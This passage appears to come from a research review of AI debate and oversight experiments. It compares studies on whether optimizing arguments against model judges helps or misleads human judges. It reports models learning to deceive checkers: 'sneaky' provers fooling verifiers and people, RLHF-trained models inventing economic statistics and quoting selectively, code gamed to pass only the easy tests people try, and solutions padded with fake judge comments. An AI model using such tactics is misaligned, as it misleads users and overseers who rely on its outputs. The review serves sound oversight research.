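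Refutation may matter more to people than to models. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had not responded properly to its opponent. None of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. The model judges had gained nothing from longer debates. But Khan and colleagues didn't vary the number of rounds for people, so these answers are only the judges' opinions about what would help.

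Human judges were also underconfident, whereas the model was overconfident. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six people's verdicts on a question and weighted each by the judge's confidence, accuracy in debate rose to between 95% and 98%. If six judges were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes, a simple majority would be right almost 99% of the time, so these judges seem to have shared few mistakes. One reason may be that each judge read a separately generated transcript, so a badly chosen quote in one debate didn't mislead everyone.

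### Did selection help people, or only debate?

These results show that arguments selected for a model can be useful to people, but not that selection made the arguments more useful. Testing this would require having the same model debate the same questions with and without selection, which Khan and colleagues didn't do with human judges.

The closest evidence comes from smaller experiments run in preparation for the main one. Accuracy in debates with finished transcripts was between 86% and 92% throughout, although the debaters chose their arguments in very different ways. The table shows four of these experiments and the main test, and its verdicts include those from consultancy.

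| Debater | How it chose arguments | Questions | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | One sample | 32 | 567 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 4, selected by GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 16 | 152 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | One sample, rewritten using the best of 8 critiques | 16 | 336 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 4, selected by GPT-4-Base | 32 | 578 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 16, selected by GPT-4-Turbo | 47 | 953 |

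If selection helped people a lot, the last row should have stood out, and it didn't. But the experiments differed in their questions, prompts and word limits. In a batch of 16 questions, a single question that everyone gets wrong lowers accuracy by about 6 points, the same as the gap between the best and worst results. The data are compatible with either no benefit from selection or a gain of several points.

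The debaters in the first row used no selection, and people still judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4 debaters with human judges in the study that introduced consultancy. According to Kenton and colleagues (2026), that study found debate effective with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues got a better result from a GPT-4 model without best-of-n, so selection can't explain why the two studies disagree, though differences in prompts or debate format might.

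Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker debaters with human judges, who gave 519 verdicts on 32 new questions. With model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 arguments had an Elo rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with the best of 4 had 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the best of 16 had −60. These ratings imply that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 59% of the time and that Claude would beat GPT-3.5-Turbo 69% of the time.

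People were less accurate with either of the two weaker debaters than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. But they were about equally accurate with each of the weaker two, even though those were further apart in Elo than Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that people would rank the debaters differently than models do, because different things persuade people and models.

That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Each debater argued against a copy of itself, so the results measure how accurate people were, not which debater they found more persuasive. The samples were also small. If the verdicts were split evenly between the two debaters and between debate and consultancy, each accuracy figure is based on about 130 verdicts and has a standard error of at least 3 points. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

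The result gives a small reason to doubt that selection mainly exploited the model judges' quirks. GPT-3.5-Turbo had much more selection than Claude. If the extra selection had only made its arguments more appealing to the model judges, without helping people, GPT-3.5-Turbo should have done even worse with human judges than its Elo rating implied, but it did better. However, the two debaters are different models, so selection may have had nothing to do with the difference.

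### Evidence that persuades people of right and wrong answers

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, compared several ways of optimizing against a model judge and tested each on people. Each agent had an assigned answer to a reading-comprehension question and could argue for it only by quoting a sentence from the passage. The agent's task was to choose the sentence that would best convince the judge, a question-answering model. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge. Others learned to predict the judge's reaction and chose a sentence without consulting the judge.

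The researchers then showed people the question, the possible answers and one chosen sentence, but not the passage, and there was no opponent. They used 100 questions from each of two collections of English exams, RACE and DREAM, and collected five responses for every combination of question and assigned answer. On RACE, which has four options per question, people chose the best agent's answer 42.0% of the time, compared with 25% when they saw no sentence and 41.6% when they saw one that a person had picked for the same purpose. An agent optimized against a model was therefore about as persuasive to people as a human was.

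The persuasion worked for both correct and incorrect answers.

| What people saw (RACE) | Chose the agent's answer when it was correct | Chose the agent's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| The best agent's sentence | 74.6% | 31.1% |

The chosen sentences raised people's support for correct answers by 22 points and for wrong answers by 15, which gave correct answers an advantage but also made people easier to mislead.

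Searching harder for what swayed the judge didn't make the evidence more persuasive to people. Search agents were especially good at convincing the model they searched against. On RACE, though, they convinced people only 38.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the best agent that had learned to predict the same judge. Perez and colleagues suggest that search sometimes finds sentences that sway the judge for no good reason. For example, when a question asked for the former name of a Chinese tower, search agents convinced the judge of two wrong names with sentences that weren't evidence for either. A learned agent may be unable to predict such quirks, so it relies on sentences that make sense more generally. On DREAM, the two kinds of agent did about equally well with people.

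In a second test, competing agents each contributed a sentence for their own answer, and people read all the sentences together, much like a debate without replies. People reached up to 73.2% accuracy on RACE and 83.8% on DREAM while reading about a fifth of each passage, compared with 82.3% and 93.0% when they read the full passages.

The DREAM results show that persuasiveness and accuracy can also diverge with human judges. The two search agents in the table each used a different size of the language model BERT as their judge.

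| How the sentences were chosen (DREAM) | People chose a single agent's answer | People's accuracy with all agents' sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Search against the smaller BERT | 50.5% | 83.8% |
| Search against the larger BERT | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| Similarity to the question, with no judge | Not applicable | 79.1% |

The agent that searched against the larger model was slightly more persuasive, but people were almost 9 points less accurate when its sentences for different answers competed. It was better at defending wrong answers and worse at defending correct ones. Optimizing against a judge could therefore make people more or less accurate than showing them the sentences most similar to the question. On RACE, searching against the larger model led to more accurate verdicts, so using a better judge doesn't consistently make people less accurate. With 100 questions, some of these differences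 may be due to chance.

### When the reward includes the right answer

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model against a small judge and found that its solutions became easier for people to check. Unlike most debate training, their method also uses correct answers in the reward.

A large model, the prover, solves grade-school math problems, and a small model, the verifier, scores the solutions. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the prover. The researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then train the prover to write solutions that convince the verifier, correct ones in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role.

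The reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem and role. In the helpful role, a solution that scores 0.6 above average gets a reward of 0.6 if it is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed. Every solution at or below the average gets −1. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier from its original state, with the latest solutions added to its examples, so that it learns to recognize the newest tricks.

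They then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from one round to the next. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. A prover trained only to reach correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people judged them more slowly and less accurately.

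Optimizing against a much smaller model can therefore help people, at least on easy mathematics problems with known answers. Debaters usually have to learn without those answers. Kirchner and colleagues came closer to that situation by rewarding the prover only with the verifier's score, though they still retrained the verifier on correct answers between rounds. In a pilot study, people were not significantly more accurate at judging these solutions in later rounds.

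In the same pilot, people judged the sneaky prover's solutions fairly accurately at first but got worse over successive rounds, which suggests that learning to fool the small verifier also made the prover better at fooling people. But the pilot had only 10 judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have made the later solutions seem more deceptive than they were, and practice could have hidden a larger effect. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

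Some of the tricks that worked on the verifier would fool few people. One problem asked how many trees a man needs to cut down to burn five logs a day from November through February, if each tree gives 75 logs. A sneaky solution from a late round counted 11 days in November and 14 in the whole period, and concluded that he needed 17 trees. The small verifier gave this solution a high score, although the right answer is 8.

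In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust in later rounds, and the provers trained against it wrote solutions that were hard to read. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, but they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. If their suspicion is right, a judge closer to the debater in ability may be a worse substitute for a person, even though it judges better.

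Neither the verifier nor the human judges receive arguments from an opponent, so Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to consultancy. The sneaky prover is an adversary only during training, when it supplies examples that make the verifier harder to fool.

### When the reward is human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on predicted human approval can make people worse at spotting errors. Such training should still avoid the quirks of an ordinary model judge, because the standard comes from people's opinions.

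Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one for QuALITY reading questions and one for programming. The reading model chose one of two answers and argued for it, with no opponent. Its reward came from one of two models of human judgment, one trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded programs that passed each problem's two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

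The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions for each task. For the reading task, 35 people could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Source of the reward | Wrong human verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
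| Reading, verdicts from Khan and colleagues | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were hardly any more likely to be correct. In the first row, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

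The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence, quote selectively and stop contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. One judge agreed with the model and cited its fabricated economic statistics as a reason. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the human judge wrote.

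The programming result is a reason to be cautious about using a model judge merely because it resembles people. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts, yet a model trained on it still learned to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself.

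When a judge is fine-tuned on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues' was, good arguments that persuade it may therefore be more likely to help people, but tricks that exploit it may also be more likely to work on them. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters that faced an opponent, while the models in this experiment had none. That difference may matter a great deal, because an opponent could have pointed out that the economic statistics were invented or supplied an input that made the program fail.

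The table compares what each experiment optimized and what its human judges saw.

| Experiment | Target of the optimization | Did people see an opposing side? | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A model judge's approval | Yes | High accuracy, but the contribution of selection is unknown |
| Perez and colleagues, single agents | A question-answering model's choice | No | More likely to accept both correct and wrong answers |
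| Perez and colleagues, competing agents | A question-answering model's choice | Yes, but without replies | More or less accurate than with unoptimized quotes |
| Kirchner and colleagues, helpful prover | A small model's approval and the correct answer | No | More accurate |
| Wen and colleagues | Predicted human approval, or easy tests | No | Less accurate |

The evidence doesn't include a test with human judges of debaters trained against both a model judge and an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters this way, as did the 2026 DeepMind team, but both groups tested them only with model judges. Carro and colleagues used human judges but didn't compare trained and untrained debaters.

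### Is a human judge the right test?

A debater that helps only model judges is of little use if people give the final verdicts, as in the original proposal. Kirchner and colleagues likewise study small models mainly as substitutes for people, and say that legibility to humans is what eventually matters.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters have similar architectures and training data. A person overseeing a system far more capable than any human might fail in quite different ways from a model judge. But the researchers also think developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, a model judge is a realistic test in its own right, and it matters less whether the results hold for people.

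On this view, tests with human judges can even be misleading. A person would probably reject solutions like those of the DeepMind proposer that had no critic, which were padded with fake comments from the judge. But that wouldn't help if a model were giving the rewards. Conversely, a debater might fail to help people who have three minutes to read a passage but still help a model that can check every line.

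Testing on people is still useful even if models will be the judges, because a second model often shares the first one's errors and a human is less likely to. If people also become more accurate as debaters get stronger, quirks that only models have can't explain the improvement. But people have weaknesses too, and models trained to please people may have learned some of them.

The choice of judge also matters more for judge accuracy than for proposer accuracy. The 4-point gain that Arnesen and colleagues measured with their model judge could be larger, smaller or absent with human judges, whereas the correctness of the DeepMind proposer's answers doesn't depend on who reads them. It is still unknown whether training would have improved that proposer as much if people had supplied the rewards.

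Many tasks debate is meant for have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues mention open-ended research and difficult value judgments as examples. People will have to decide whether a model judge is reliable on such tasks, even if they never judge an individual debate during training. Wen and colleagues warn that developers may miss a problem if they check only a few outputs, because the outputs can mislead them too.
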